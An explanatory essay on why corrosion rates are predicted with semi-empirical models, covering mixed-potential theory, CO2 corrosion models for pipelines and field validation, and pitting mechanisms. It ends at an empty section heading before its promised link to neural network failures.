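# Why corrosion prediction remains semi-empirical, and what this suggests about predicting neural network failures

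## The electrochemistry of corrosion and the meaning of a semi-empirical prediction

Corrosion is the degradation of a material by a chemical reaction with its surroundings. Rust on iron is the familiar form, but pits in stainless steel, cracks in pressurised piping and the slow thinning of a pipeline from the inside are harder to see. The US National Research Council's *Research Opportunities in Corrosion Science and Engineering* (2011) cites studies that put the cost of premature materials degradation at roughly 3 percent of GDP in industrialised countries. It also describes a survey of almost 200 practitioners, most with more than 15 years of experience in corrosion. One of their complaints was the lack of reliable models to predict lifetimes.

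Chemists have understood the reactions that corrode metals for decades, and the basic theory fits on a page. Engineers still predict corrosion rates with semi-empirical equations, which take their form from theory and their coefficients from measurement. Working through the theory with numbers shows why.

### The corrosion cell

A metal corroding in water behaves like a short-circuited battery. At some sites on its surface, called anodes, metal atoms give up electrons and enter the water as ions. For iron, the reaction is Fe → Fe²⁺ + 2e⁻. The electrons travel through the metal to other sites, called cathodes, where something in the water takes them up. In acid this is usually hydrogen ions (2H⁺ + 2e⁻ → H₂), and in aerated water it is often dissolved oxygen (O₂ + 4H⁺ + 4e⁻ → 2H₂O). Ions moving through the water complete the circuit.

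According to DoITPoMS's *Kinetics of Aqueous Corrosion*, a teaching text from the University of Cambridge, corrosion can proceed however far apart the anode and cathode are, as long as electrons can flow between them through the metal and ions through the electrolyte. Because charge cannot build up, the metal releases electrons exactly as fast as the cathodic reaction consumes them, so anything that slows one reaction slows the other.

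### Whether a metal can corrode

Each of the two reactions has an equilibrium potential, the voltage at which it runs forwards and backwards equally fast. The Nernst equation gives it:

E = E° + (RT/nF) ln Q

E° is the potential under standard conditions, R the gas constant, T the absolute temperature, n the number of electrons and F Faraday's constant, 96,485 coulombs per mole. Q is the ratio of the activities (effective concentrations) of the oxidised and reduced species. Voltages here are relative to the standard hydrogen electrode, the conventional zero.

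Iron has a standard potential of about −0.44 V at 25 °C. In water that holds dissolved iron at an activity of 10⁻⁶, the Nernst equation gives it an equilibrium potential of −0.617 V. The potential of the hydrogen reaction is zero at pH 0 and falls by 0.059 V for each unit of pH, so at pH 4 it is −0.236 V. Electrons flow from the reaction with the lower potential to the one with the higher, so iron can corrode in this water, with a driving force of 0.381 V.

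In the 1950s and 1960s Marcel Pourbaix turned this kind of calculation into a map, with potential on one axis and pH on the other. *Modeling of Aqueous Corrosion* (Anderko, 2010) describes how to construct one. The modeler lists every solid and dissolved species that the metal can form, writes the reactions that connect them, and plots where each reaction is at equilibrium. A boundary between a solid and a dissolved species needs a cut-off concentration, typically a small one such as the activity of 10⁻⁶ used above. Two dashed lines show where water is stable. Water breaks down to hydrogen below line *a* and to oxygen above line *b*.

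The Pourbaix diagram has regions of immunity, where the bare metal is stable, regions of corrosion, where a dissolved species is stable, and regions of passivation, where a solid oxide or hydroxide is stable. According to Anderko, only immunity has a strict thermodynamic meaning, which is that a metal in that region cannot corrode, however long it is exposed. In a corrosion region, the actual rate may be high or negligible. In a passivation region, a poorly soluble oxide exists, which is usually necessary for protection but does not guarantee it. The diagram therefore shows whether corrosion is possible, but not how fast it will proceed.

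Even this part of the theory depends on measured numbers. The equilibrium lines come from tabulated thermochemical data, and the classical theory of non-ideal solutions holds only up to about 0.01 mol per litre, so models of stronger solutions add fitted interaction terms. But these data transfer well between systems. The energy of formation of a dissolved iron ion is the same in a beaker and in a pipeline, so one good measurement is enough. The constants in the rate equations transfer much less well.

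### How fast it corrodes

To leave the metal, an ion has to cross the electrical double layer, a thin region of separated charge at the surface, and climb an energy barrier on the way. Raising the metal's potential above equilibrium by an amount η, the overpotential, lowers that barrier by a fraction α of the added electrical energy. Reaction rates depend exponentially on the height of the barrier, and so does the current:

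i = i₀ exp(αzFη/RT), which rearranges to η = b log(i/i₀)

In this equation, known as the Tafel relation, i is the current per unit area and z is the number of electrons in the slowest step. The Tafel slope b = 2.303RT/(αzF) is the extra voltage needed to increase the current tenfold. The exchange current density i₀ is the current per unit area that flows in each direction at equilibrium, so it measures how readily the reaction runs on a given surface. For a single-electron step with α = 0.5, the slope at 25 °C is 0.118 V per decade of current.

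On a freely corroding metal, the current from the metal dissolving rises with potential, while the current from the reduction of hydrogen ions or oxygen falls. No outside wire carries current away, so the metal settles at the potential where the two currents balance, called the corrosion potential. The current of each reaction at that potential is the corrosion current. Electrochemists call this account mixed-potential theory.

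Faraday's law then converts the current density i into the thickness of metal lost per second, iM/(zFρ), where M is the molar mass, ρ the density and z now the number of electrons each dissolving atom gives up. For iron, 1 µA/cm² corresponds to a loss of about 11.6 µm a year.

Real surfaces often depart from the straight Tafel lines. Dissolved oxygen has to diffuse to the metal, and beyond a certain current the corrosion rate follows the oxygen supply, which depends on how the water flows. On iron and copper, the escape of hydrogen from the surface usually limits hydrogen evolution. According to DoITPoMS, relatively few metals, such as cadmium, mercury and lead, behave as the Tafel analysis predicts.

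### A worked example

Suppose the iron sits in oxygen-free acid at pH 4, with the equilibrium potentials calculated above. The other inputs are illustrative values. Iron dissolution has an exchange current of 10⁻⁸ A/cm² and a slope of 0.04 V per decade. Hydrogen evolution has an exchange current of 10⁻⁶ A/cm² and a slope of 0.12 V per decade. Setting the two currents equal gives

log i(corr) = (E(H) − E(Fe) + b(Fe) log i₀(Fe) + b(H) log i₀(H)) / (b(Fe) + b(H))

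= (0.381 − 0.32 − 0.72) / 0.16 = −4.12

The corrosion current is therefore about 76 µA/cm², and the iron loses about 0.9 mm a year. The table repeats the calculation with one input changed at a time.

| Change to the inputs | Corrosion potential (V) | Corrosion current (µA/cm²) | Metal loss (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −0.46 | 76 | 0.9 |
| Hydrogen exchange current ten times higher | −0.43 | 428 | 5.0 |
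| Iron exchange current ten times higher | −0.49 | 135 | 1.6 |
| Iron slope 0.03 V per decade | −0.49 | 138 | 1.6 |
| Iron slope 0.06 V per decade | −0.41 | 28 | 0.3 |

A tenfold rise in the hydrogen exchange current multiplies the corrosion rate by 10^0.75, or about 5.6. The equations are the same in both rows, and so are the metal, the acid and the driving force. For this idealised case the theory is complete, and the answer still moves from 0.9 to 5 mm a year with one constant that depends on the surface and has to be measured. (The example also leaves out diffusion, which in still water at this pH would hold the real rate down.)

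Measured exchange currents differ by much more than a factor of ten. Kita's *Periodic Variation of Exchange Current Density of Hydrogen Electrode Reaction* (1966) compiled about a decade of careful measurements. The logarithm of the exchange current for hydrogen ranged from −1.2 on palladium to −12.9 on lead. On gold alone it ranged from −3.15 to −7.04, and for most metals the reported values varied by about two orders of magnitude. Kita listed the bulk metal, the state of its surface and the solution among the possible causes. The values agree more closely for iron, where one group reported −5.18 in hydrochloric acid and another −5.65 in sulphuric acid. This threefold difference would change the rate in the example by a little more than a factor of two.

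The iron side of the calculation has the same problem. Nešić (2007), reviewing models of pipeline corrosion, reports that the exchange current for iron dissolution differed by an order of magnitude between two mild steels, X65 and St52. *Investigation of Iron Dissolution Mechanism in Acidic Solutions* (Moradighadi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes experiments that gave different slopes of 30, 40 and 60 mV per decade. Heusler explained the 30 mV slope by an adsorbed intermediate that acts as a catalyst, and Bockris, Despic and Drazic explained the 40 mV slope by two successive single-electron steps. Later measurements with alternating current led Keddam and co-workers to propose three parallel paths. The last two rows of the table probably overstate the effect of the slope, since anyone who fitted a different slope to the same data would also get a different exchange current. Even so,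 researchers were still investigating the mechanism of iron dissolution in acid in 2024.

DoITPoMS describes an experiment that shows the effect of the surface directly. Zinc granules are placed in hydrochloric acid, first alone and then mixed with copper granules, with the total surface area roughly constant. The copper does not corrode, but the zinc dissolved ten times faster with copper present because hydrogen forms far more readily on copper than on zinc.

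### What the theory predicts well

Thermodynamics can still reliably predict which way a reaction will go from tabulated data. DoITPoMS's *The Nernst Equation and Pourbaix Diagrams* concludes that gold never corrodes in an aqueous environment, because its region of immunity covers all the conditions in which a cathodic reaction can take place. Copper is immune in much oxygen-free water, but not in sulphide solutions. The diagrams can also reveal less obvious risks. When Anderko adds ammonia to the diagram for copper, a dissolved copper-ammonia complex displaces the protective oxide from part of the region where it was stable, and ammonia does attack copper alloys in steam plants.

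Theory also predicts galvanic polarity, which determines which of two connected metals will corrode. Zinc has a lower potential than steel, and tin usually has a higher one. When a coating is scratched through to the steel, a zinc coating corrodes in the steel's place, but a tin coating leaves the exposed steel to corrode. Cathodic protection uses the same principle. Engineers connect a buried pipe or a ship's hull to a block of zinc or magnesium, or to an external power supply, and the incoming electrons lower the steel's potential towards its region of immunity.

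These successes all concern a direction or a limit, and they rely on numbers that describe substances rather than particular surfaces. The current needed to protect a given hull, however, depends on rates. Taylor and Ke (2021), in *Investigations of the intrinsic corrosion and hydrogen susceptibility of metals and alloys*, write that first-principles prediction of corrosion has generally stopped at Pourbaix diagrams, similar diagrams for hot gases and the galvanic ranking of metals, though they argue that quantum-mechanical calculation can now go further.

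### Mechanistic, semi-empirical and empirical models

Corrosion engineers classify models by how much they draw on theory. A mechanistic model consists of equations for the processes that produce the outcome, such as the Tafel lines and the current balance above. A semi-empirical model takes its form from theory and its coefficients from a fit to measurements of the outcome it predicts. A purely empirical model is a curve fitted to data, and its constants have no physical meaning.

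Nešić links the distinction between mechanistic, semi-empirical and empirical models to how well they extrapolate. He says all three can interpolate well if the calibration data are good enough. Outside the range of those data, by his account, a mechanistic model still gives good predictions, a semi-empirical one can give unreliable and sometimes physically unrealistic results, and an empirical one gives predictions with no assurance of accuracy. He also admits that the grouping is arbitrary and that some constants in mechanistic models come from comparing predictions with experiments.

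Definitions of "mechanistic" and "semi-empirical" vary. *Review of CO2 Corrosion Modeling for Carbon Capture, Utilization and Storage (CCUS)* (2026), from Aalborg University, defines a mechanistic model as one that needs little or no experimental data, and notes that different publications have called the same early pipeline models empirical, semi-empirical and mechanistic. The iron example suggests why, since the same equation can be mechanistic or semi-empirical depending on where the exchange currents come from. The calculation is mechanistic throughout if they come from separate laboratory measurements of each reaction, but semi-empirical if an engineer adjusts them until the computed rate matches the weight loss of steel samples in the plant. The difference matters because the adjusted constants absorb the effects of whatever the equation leaves out, such as surface deposits, flow and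 impurities, and there is no reason to expect those to be the same in the next plant.

The National Research Council describes pure determinism as an ideal that is probably never achieved, and suggests that combining deterministic and empirical models could be the most effective way to predict corrosion damage.

An investigator can explain a perforated pipe by identifying the corrosion products, analysing the water and correctly naming the anodic and cathodic reactions. But the same explanation would fit a pipe that lost 0.9 mm a year and one that lost 5 mm. Predicting the rate requires knowing the constants beforehand, for a surface that will change over years of service. Engineers often need to predict where the pipe will corrode too, which the calculation above cannot do because it treats the whole surface as uniform.

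### Films, cracks and the engineering use of predictions

The location of corrosion matters most in the alloys that resist it best. Stainless steels and nickel alloys resist corrosion because an oxide layer a few nanometres thick, the passive film, separates the metal from the water. As the potential of such an alloy rises, the dissolution current climbs to a peak and then drops to a low, nearly constant value once the film has formed. Uniform corrosion almost stops, but local attack can still occur where the film breaks down, so the average corrosion rate is a poor guide to when the wall will leak.

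Stress corrosion cracking (SCC) occurs when a susceptible metal is under tensile stress in a corrosive environment, often at stresses the metal would bear indefinitely in dry air. Engineers describe the mechanical side with the stress intensity factor K, a measure of the stress field at the tip of a crack. For a simple crack of depth a under a stress σ, K = Yσ√(πa), where Y depends on the geometry. With Y = 1, a 2 mm crack under 200 MPa has a K of about 16 MPa√m. Engineers can calculate K accurately, but how fast a crack grows at a given K also depends on the chemistry at its tip.

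Predicting failure from the processes that cause it is called physics of failure. According to IEEE's *Physics Of Failure*, the practice began in microelectronics in the 1960s, when engineers found that models with a constant failure rate described the wear-out of semiconductor devices poorly. It treats a failure as the deterministic result of stress exceeding strength at a particular location. An analyst identifies the mechanism, picks the equation that governs it and calculates a time to failure. IEEE describes this as prediction from first principles, but the equations it names include the Arrhenius relation for processes that speed up with heat, and the activation energy in that relation generally comes from accelerated tests. By the definitions above, much of physics of failure is therefore semi-empirical.

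Predictions of this kind are often used in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. A safety case requires a bound on the corrosion rate that the evidence can support, rather than an exact rate, and a plan in case the bound is wrong. For low-carbon steel, designers traditionally make the wall thicker. If they expect it to lose 0.1 mm a year over 30 years, they add at least 3 mm, and inspectors measure the thickness that remains.

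## Carbon dioxide corrosion of steel pipelines, where the reactions are known and the models disagree

A designer choosing the wall thickness of a pipeline has to predict how fast the steel will corrode. Oil and gas pipelines usually corrode on the inside because of carbon dioxide, which comes out of the ground with the oil and gas and dissolves in the water that travels with them. Engineers call this sweet corrosion, to distinguish it from the sour corrosion caused by hydrogen sulphide (H₂S). Oil companies and universities have studied sweet corrosion since the 1970s and have built more than a dozen models of it. These groups largely agree on the chemistry, but their models can predict very different corrosion rates for the same pipe.

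### From dissolved gas to dissolved iron

When carbon dioxide dissolves in water, a small part reacts with water to form carbonic acid (CO₂ + H₂O ⇌ H₂CO₃). The acid splits into a hydrogen ion and a bicarbonate ion (HCO₃⁻), and some of the bicarbonate splits into another hydrogen ion and a carbonate ion (CO₃²⁻). Hydrogen ions and carbonic acid diffuse to the steel, where iron dissolves and supplies the electrons that form hydrogen gas. If enough dissolved iron and carbonate build up near the surface, they precipitate as iron carbonate (FeCO₃), which can form a protective layer.

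In a weakly acidic solution of a strong acid, the steel soon uses up the hydrogen ions near its surface, and diffusion then limits the corrosion rate. Carbonic acid largely removes that limit because it is another source of hydrogen. Nešić explains that water containing CO₂ therefore corrodes steel much faster than a strong acid at the same pH. But dissolved CO₂ turns into carbonic acid slowly, which limits the supply of the acid, so the maximum rate of hydrogen evolution depends less on flow speed than it would if only diffusion limited it.

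Some details of the mechanism are still uncertain. Nešić wrote in 2007 that after more than three decades of intense research, nobody knew for certain whether carbonic acid takes up electrons directly or splits first. He also criticised how modelers had treated iron dissolution. Many had borrowed a mechanism that Bockris and colleagues found in strong acids, in which the rate rises in proportion to hydroxide ion concentration. Bockris's data showed this dependence weakening rapidly above pH 4, where most CO₂ corrosion takes place.

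### The de Waard-Milliams equation

In the 1970s C. de Waard and D.E. Milliams of Shell reduced this chemistry to an equation with two inputs, temperature and the pressure of CO₂. A widely used version is

log V = 5.8 − 1710/T + 0.67 log pCO₂

V is the corrosion rate in millimetres a year, T is the temperature in kelvin, and pCO₂ is the partial pressure of CO₂ in bar (the part of the total gas pressure that CO₂ contributes). At 60 °C (333 K) and 1 bar of CO₂, the last term is zero and log V = 5.8 − 5.13 = 0.67, so the predicted corrosion rate is about 4.6 mm a year. At 10 bar, it is about 22 mm a year.

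The temperature term has the Arrhenius form used for reaction rates, with an activation energy of about 33 kJ/mol. Mixed-potential theory can also account for most of the pressure term. With the Tafel slopes from the earlier worked example (0.04 V per decade for iron and 0.12 V per decade for hydrogen), the corrosion current varies as the cathodic rate constant to the power 0.75 and the anodic rate constant to the power 0.25. The carbonic acid concentration is proportional to pCO₂. In water that contains only CO₂, the hydrogen ion concentration rises as the square root of pCO₂, so the hydroxide ion concentration falls by the same factor. If carbonic acid takes up electrons directly and iron dissolves by the Bockris mechanism, the exponent on pCO₂ is 0.75 − 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.625. If iron dissolution does not depend on pH, as Videm measured above about pH 4.2, the exponent is 0.75.

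The value in the equation, 0.67, lies between these two. At 60 °C and 10 bar the three exponents give about 20, 22 and 26 mm a year, so the dispute over the mechanism makes little difference to the rate. The constant 5.8, which sets the overall level, matters much more. It can't be derived from the mechanism, so it comes from laboratory tests, and it varies with the steel. Nešić reports that de Waard and colleagues later sorted their steels into two groups by heat treatment and fitted separate constants to each, which improved the agreement with their data.

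The equation is therefore semi-empirical by the definitions used here. It describes bare steel in water that contains little except CO₂. Later versions multiply the result by correction factors for conditions that the basic equation leaves out, such as protective layers and less acidic water.

### What the Ohio models calculate and what they fit

Nešić and colleagues at Ohio University took a different approach with MULTICORP, a computer model that represents each step of the process separately. In *CO2 Corrosion Model Verification Using Field Data*, Wang and Nešić list the model's main parts as the electrochemical reactions at the steel, the movement of dissolved species through the flowing water and any porous layer, the chemical reactions in the water, and the growth of iron carbonate. A linked flow model predicts how oil, water and gas are distributed in the pipe.

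The model can calculate much of this from general data. It finds the composition of the water from tabulated equilibrium constants and the requirement that positive and negative charges balance. When the pH is unknown, as is usual in the field, the modeler can calculate it from the measured bicarbonate by solving a cubic equation. Diffusion coefficients and the laws of fluid flow determine how fast each species reaches the steel. Balancing the anodic and cathodic currents then gives the corrosion potential and the corrosion rate.

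Other parameters must come from experiments on steel. They include the exchange currents, which differ from one steel to another, and the constants that set how fast iron carbonate precipitates. If operators add an inhibitor, a chemical that adsorbs on the steel and slows the reactions, the model also needs a measured relation between the inhibitor's concentration and the fraction of the surface it covers.

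Wang and Nešić describe MULTICORP as mechanistic but report that its developers calibrated it extensively with laboratory corrosion data, so to that extent it is also semi-empirical. Many of its constants each describe one process, so researchers can check them separately, which is an advantage over a single fitted equation. Wang and Nešić argue that users can therefore extrapolate it beyond the calibration data with much more confidence.

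### Why the industry models disagree

Between 1998 and 2008, the Institute for Energy Technology (IFE) in Norway ran three joint projects with the oil industry that compared corrosion models and built a database of more than 80 field cases. Nyborg (2008), in *Status on CO2 corrosion prediction document*, lists 18 models that the projects evaluated, including MULTICORP and models from Shell, BP, Total and several universities. Nyborg reports that the models "can give very different results", and attributes the main differences to how they predict protective layers and whether oil or water wets the steel. He gives the same two causes in *Overview of CO2 Corrosion Models for Wells and Pipelines* (2002) and *CO2 Corrosion Models for Oil and Gas Production Systems* (2010).

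Pipeline & Gas Journal (2016) compared 13 models with corrosion rates measured under two sets of field conditions and reported that some models predicted less than a tenth of the measured rate in some cases. The figure deserves some caution because the article appeared in a trade magazine and was written with open hostility to the claims of model developers. With an underestimate of that size, a pipe wall designed to last 30 years could be gone in three.

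Protective layers cause the models to disagree because a small change in conditions can decide whether a layer forms. Iron carbonate precipitates once the water holds more dissolved iron and carbonate than it can keep in solution. Precipitation alone does not protect the steel, because the metal keeps corroding under the layer and leaves voids that new iron carbonate has to fill. The layer becomes dense if precipitation is faster than corrosion and stays porous if it is slower. According to Nešić, a dense layer about 1 µm thick can protect the steel, while a porous one of 100 µm does not. In one experiment at 80 °C and pH 6.6, with 250 parts per million (ppm) of dissolved iron, a dense layer 4 to 6 µm thick formed within ten hours and the corrosion rate dropped rapidly.

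The corrosion rate thus partly determines the layer that controls it. A model that slightly overestimates the rate on bare steel may also predict that corrosion undermines the layer faster than the layer can grow, and so keep predicting a high rate after the real pipe has become protected. Heat speeds up both corrosion and the precipitation that forms the layer, so where a layer can form, the corrosion rate usually peaks between 60 and 80 °C and then falls. Two models can agree closely at 40 °C and differ greatly at 90 °C if only one predicts a protective layer.

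Nešić gives an example in which an error in the water analysis changes the prediction of whether a protective layer forms. A brine at 80 °C, under 1 bar of CO₂, appears to contain 0.013 mol of bicarbonate per litre. This implies a pH of 6.3, and with only 1 ppm of dissolved iron the supersaturation of iron carbonate is about 15, so a protective layer is likely. But the usual test, a titration, can count acetate from organic acids as bicarbonate. If 0.010 mol of the total is acetate, the true bicarbonate concentration is 0.003 mol per litre and the pH is 5.6. At a fixed CO₂ pressure the carbonate concentration varies as the square of the bicarbonate concentration, so the supersaturation falls by a factor of about 19, to roughly 0.8. Below 1, iron carbonate cannot precipitate, and the steel stays bare. Nešić notes that analysts often did not test oilfield brines for acetic acid.

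Oil wetting creates a similar divide. Steel corrodes only where water touches it. Oil that flows fast enough can carry the water as droplets, but in a slower flow the water settles and runs along the bottom of the pipe. A model has to predict which will happen from the flow rates, the fraction of water, the slope of the pipe and the properties of the liquids. The corrosion rate may be close to zero if the water stays in droplets, but steel under a continuous layer of water corrodes at the full rate. Some crude oils also contain compounds that inhibit corrosion, and Nešić writes that little is known about them. Corrosion rates in the field are often much lower than in laboratory tests without crude oil.

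In both cases the disagreement comes from a threshold. The models agree better on the worst case, bare steel wetted by water, because predicting it doesn't require determining whether something protects the steel.

An operators' group that worked alongside the IFE projects drafted a guideline for predicting CO₂ corrosion and dealt with the disagreement between models by asking for less precision. The draft Nyborg describes sorts pipes into five levels of severity, from below 0.01 mm a year to above 10 mm a year, and each of the three middle levels spans a factor of ten. The example of 4.6 mm a year falls in the fourth level, from 1 to 10 mm. An earlier version described only a few selected models, but the 2008 version listed all the models the projects had evaluated and left the choice to the user.

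### Predictions compared with field measurements

Wang and Nešić tested MULTICORP on several pipelines and wells. Nešić had developed the model, so the test was not independent, but they report the conditions in enough detail to show where the predictions succeeded and what they depended on.

Their first case is a 6 km section of an offshore oil pipeline at about 40 °C, with 3 percent CO₂ in the gas. An inspection device that travels through the pipe had measured the metal loss. The predicted rates were close to the highest measured ones, which is on the safe side, but they depended on an assumption about H₂S. The reported level was 15 ppm, but H₂S reacts with the steel to form iron sulphide, and the operator suggested that most of it had gone by the time the fluids reached this section. Wang and Nešić therefore assumed 0.5 ppm at the start of the section, falling to zero. When they assumed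 a few ppm instead, the prediction moved close to the average measured rate. At the full 15 ppm, it fell to about 0.4 mm a year, below the lowest measured rates. The model's prediction could therefore be high, about right or low, depending on an H₂S concentration that nobody had measured in that section.

The second case is a pipeline carrying oil, gas and water, where the measured rates ranged from 0 to 0.9 mm a year along 6.3 km of pipe. The predictions fell within that range, near the top for the first 4 km and near the bottom for the last 2 km. Wang and Nešić question whether such scattered data are valid. When measurements vary this much, almost any moderate prediction will agree with some of them, so the case is a weak test of the model.

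The third case is a well at 91 to 116 °C and up to 276 bar, partly outside the software's recommended limits. Field reports gave corrosion rates of 1 to 5 mm a year, and a leak confirmed that corrosion was severe. The model predicted much more than 5 mm a year, especially near the bottom of the well. Together with the first case, this gives mixed evidence on whether mechanistic models extrapolate well. The water flow in the first case was also outside the calibrated range, but Wang and Nešić wrote that they did not consider this a problem because of the model's theoretical basis, and the prediction was reasonable. The hot well also contained 2.5 ppm of H₂S, so the error there may not have come from the extrapolation.

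The table compares MULTICORP's predictions for another well, which has no H₂S, with those of the simpler, uncorrected de Waard-Milliams equation at the same temperatures and pressure. It covers six operating conditions, all at 1.56 bar of CO₂.

| Temperature (°C) | de Waard-Milliams equation (mm a year) | MULTICORP (mm a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 57 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 66 | 7.7 | 5.3 |
| 80 | 12.2 | 6.9 |
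| 85 | 14.3 | 7.5 |
| 104 | 24.9 | 10.3 |
| 107 | 27.0 | 10.9 |

The field rates ranged from 4.6 to 10 mm a year, so MULTICORP's predictions match them closely. The simple equation's prediction is about 30 percent above MULTICORP's at 57 °C and two and a half times as high at 107 °C. One reason is that the equation does not include the water's pH, which was about 5 in this well, compared with about 4 or a little less in condensed water saturated with CO₂. The comparison favours the more detailed model, at least for hot wells. It would be a stronger test if the field data gave a temperature for each measured rate instead of only a range of rates.

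In two more cases without H₂S, the model was less accurate. For one pipeline, Wang and Nešić lacked a detailed water analysis, so they used the pH of pure water under the same CO₂ pressure, and the model predicted about twice the measured rate. For the other, the measured rate was about 1.1 mm a year. The model predicted 2.6 mm a year with 49 ppm of bicarbonate and 100 ppm of acetic acid, but 0.46 mm with 100 ppm of bicarbonate and no acetic acid. The other conditions hardly changed, so modest differences in the water analysis altered the prediction more than fivefold.

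### Whether the inputs matter more than the model

*Improvements on de Waard Milliams*, a 2002 paper by engineers working on successors to the de Waard-Milliams equation, argues that a model's accuracy matters less than knowing the main factors that make the fluids corrosive and how well the operator's corrosion control works. The acetate example and the offshore pipeline both support this view. Wang and Nešić could not have learned from a better model how much H₂S remained in the pipe.

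Suppose, for illustration, that bare steel would lose 4.6 mm a year and that an inhibitor reduces this to 0.1 mm whenever it is present. If the injection pumps run 95 percent of the time, the average loss is 0.05 × 4.6 + 0.95 × 0.1, or about 0.33 mm a year. If they run only 90 percent of the time, it is 0.55 mm. Doubling the bare-steel rate while the pumps run 95 percent of the time has almost the same effect. A model that underestimates the bare-steel rate by a factor of two therefore misses about as much corrosion as five extra percentage points of pump downtime would cause. Corrosion control matters so much because operators can reduce that downtime.

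But the disagreement Nyborg found was between the models themselves, and better measurements of a pipe would not make two models treat its iron carbonate layer the same way. *Robust prediction of CO2 corrosion rate in extraction and production hydrocarbon industry* sorts prediction errors into four types. The first is inadequate or false input data, which is the 2002 paper's concern. The others are leaving out an important factor, using a model outside its valid range, and using a model that is inaccurate for some inputs within that range. Perfect knowledge of the inputs would not remove the last type. The study included no laboratory tests and had field measurements for only a few cases, so it is better evidence that these errors occur than of how often they do.

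Errors in the inputs and errors in the model also make each other worse. Mistaking acetate for bicarbonate is serious because it can move the calculation across the threshold at which a protective layer forms, and the models disagree about that threshold. The mistake would do much less harm if the corrosion rate changed smoothly with pH. The 2002 view is therefore most convincing for bare steel and for pipes that depend on inhibitors, and weaker where a designer relies on iron carbonate or oil to protect the steel.

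Most of these models also assume that metal is lost evenly across the surface. Nešić considers uniform CO₂ corrosion fairly well understood and localised attack much less so. Several studies he cites suggest that localised attack begins when the iron carbonate layer is only partly protective. Models are also most likely to disagree about the average rate under those conditions.

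## Pitting and the statistics of the deepest pit

Stainless steels and aluminium alloys depend on passive films, so their main corrosion risk is localised attack. On an open surface this takes the form of pitting, in which the film fails at scattered points and the metal underneath dissolves quickly while the rest of the surface stays almost untouched. Researchers can explain most of the steps by which a pit starts and grows, but engineers still rely largely on statistics to predict the depth of the deepest pit in a tank or a heat exchanger.

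### How a pit starts and why most pits stop

According to *Pitting Corrosion of Metals* (Frankel, 1998), passive metals pit only in the presence of aggressive negative ions, usually chloride. Chloride ions are small and mobile, and they interfere with the formation of the protective film. Many metals also dissolve readily in chloride solutions. Pits almost always start at a flaw, such as a scratch, a grain boundary or an inclusion (a particle of foreign material left over from steelmaking). In stainless steel, the flaw is usually a manganese sulphide inclusion. *Effect of Inclusion Size on Pit Initiation at MnS in Stainless Steel*, a conference paper, describes how a trench forms at the inclusion and the steel inside the trench begins to dissolve. Pits from shallow trenches soon stop growing, while deep trenches produce stable pits. Inclusions less than 1 µm across hardly ever start a pit.

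The chemistry inside a pit then helps it grow. Oxygen in the pit runs out, so the cathodic reaction moves to the surface outside. Metal ions accumulate at the bottom, and chloride ions migrate in to balance their charge. The metal ions also react with water and release acid (for iron, Fe²⁺ + H₂O ⇌ FeOH⁺ + H⁺). The resulting acidic chloride solution prevents the passive film from re-forming.

Diffusion works against this by carrying metal ions and acid out of the pit. In the 1970s the Argentine electrochemist José Galvele worked out when the acid wins. In a narrow pit of depth x with a current density i at the bottom, metal ions leave as fast as the metal produces them once their concentration at the bottom reaches a value c given by

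x·i = nFDc

where n is the charge on each ion, F is Faraday's constant and D is the ion's diffusion coefficient. A pit keeps growing only if c is high enough to stop the film from re-forming, so there is a critical value of x·i. If the critical value is 10⁻⁴ A/cm, a pit 1 µm deep needs a current density of 1 A/cm², which removes about 0.4 µm of iron a second. A pit 100 µm deep needs only a hundredth of that. Small pits are therefore fragile, and deep ones are hard to stop.

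Galvele's criterion helps explain metastable pits, which grow to about a micrometre and then repassivate (their film re-forms). They appear at potentials well below the pitting potential. A remnant of the undermined film covers many of these pits and slows diffusion. If this cover breaks while the pit is still shallow, the solution inside becomes diluted and the pit stops growing.

The critical values in the criterion have changed more than its form. Galvele (1975), in *Mechanism of Passivity Breakdown of Pure Iron as Compared to Other Metals*, concluded that a pit as small as 2 nm could become acidic enough. Newman (2010), in *Pitting Corrosion of Metals*, reports that Galvele's critical values of x·i were about 10⁻⁶ A/cm and that modern values range up to 10⁻⁴. Most specialists now think that a pit needs a solution with at least about 1 mol of metal ions per litre and a diffusion path at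 least 0.1 to 1 µm long. (At that concentration, with a typical diffusion coefficient of 10⁻⁵ cm²/s, the formula above gives an even higher value of about 2 × 10⁻³ A/cm.) Frankel adds that in stainless steel the chloride concentration in the pit probably matters more than the acidity. Since the two rise together, a critical x·i may still correctly predict which pits are stable.

In 1997 Laycock and Newman used this theory to predict the pitting potential of stainless steel accurately, including how it varies with chloride and with the steel's molybdenum content. They measured how the steel dissolves in artificial pits, which are wires set in an insulator so that only the tip corrodes, and extrapolated to much smaller pits. Because the constants came from these separate measurements instead of a fit to pitting potentials, this was a mechanistic prediction by the definitions used here. It gives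 a threshold for pitting, but not the time or place at which a pit will start.

### The point defect model

Galvele thought the passive film had little influence on the pitting potential and mainly affected how many pits start. The point defect model, which Digby Macdonald and colleagues developed from 1981, focuses on how the film breaks. In this model, the film is an oxide with some of its ions missing. When a metal ion passes from the outer face of the film into the water, it leaves a vacancy. The vacancy moves through the film to the metal, where an atom from the metal fills it.

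Chloride ions speed up the first step. They occupy oxygen vacancies at the outer face, and this leads to the creation of more metal vacancies. If these arrive at the metal faster than metal atoms can fill them, they collect into a void under the film. The film above the void can no longer grow from below but continues to dissolve from above, so it thins and eventually bursts. The voltage at which this begins is

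V = A − (2.303RT/αF) log a(Cl⁻)

Here a(Cl⁻) is the activity of chloride, and α is now the fraction of any added voltage that falls across the boundary between film and water. The constant A contains the rates at which vacancies form and fill.

R and F are known, and T is measured directly. Researchers usually obtain α from the slope of measured breakdown voltages against the logarithm of chloride activity, and A from the overall level of those voltages. To reproduce the scatter between specimens, the model assumes that vacancies move at different speeds at different sites, and the modeler fits the width of the speed distribution to the observed scatter. Measurements on intact films can supply some of these values independently, but the model is semi-empirical when the values come from breakdown tests.

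Newman derives a similar equation from Galvele's theory, in which the pitting potential falls by 2.303RT/F, or 59 mV at 25 °C, for each tenfold rise in chloride. He reports measured slopes of 60 to 90 mV. The point defect model matches these slopes if α lies between 0.66 and 0.99. A slope of 90 mV counts somewhat against Newman's simplified equation, but the point defect model can match it only because α is adjustable. The effect of chloride is therefore weak evidence for either theory, even though the two differ on which step sets the pitting potential.

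### Why the average corrosion rate says little about perforation

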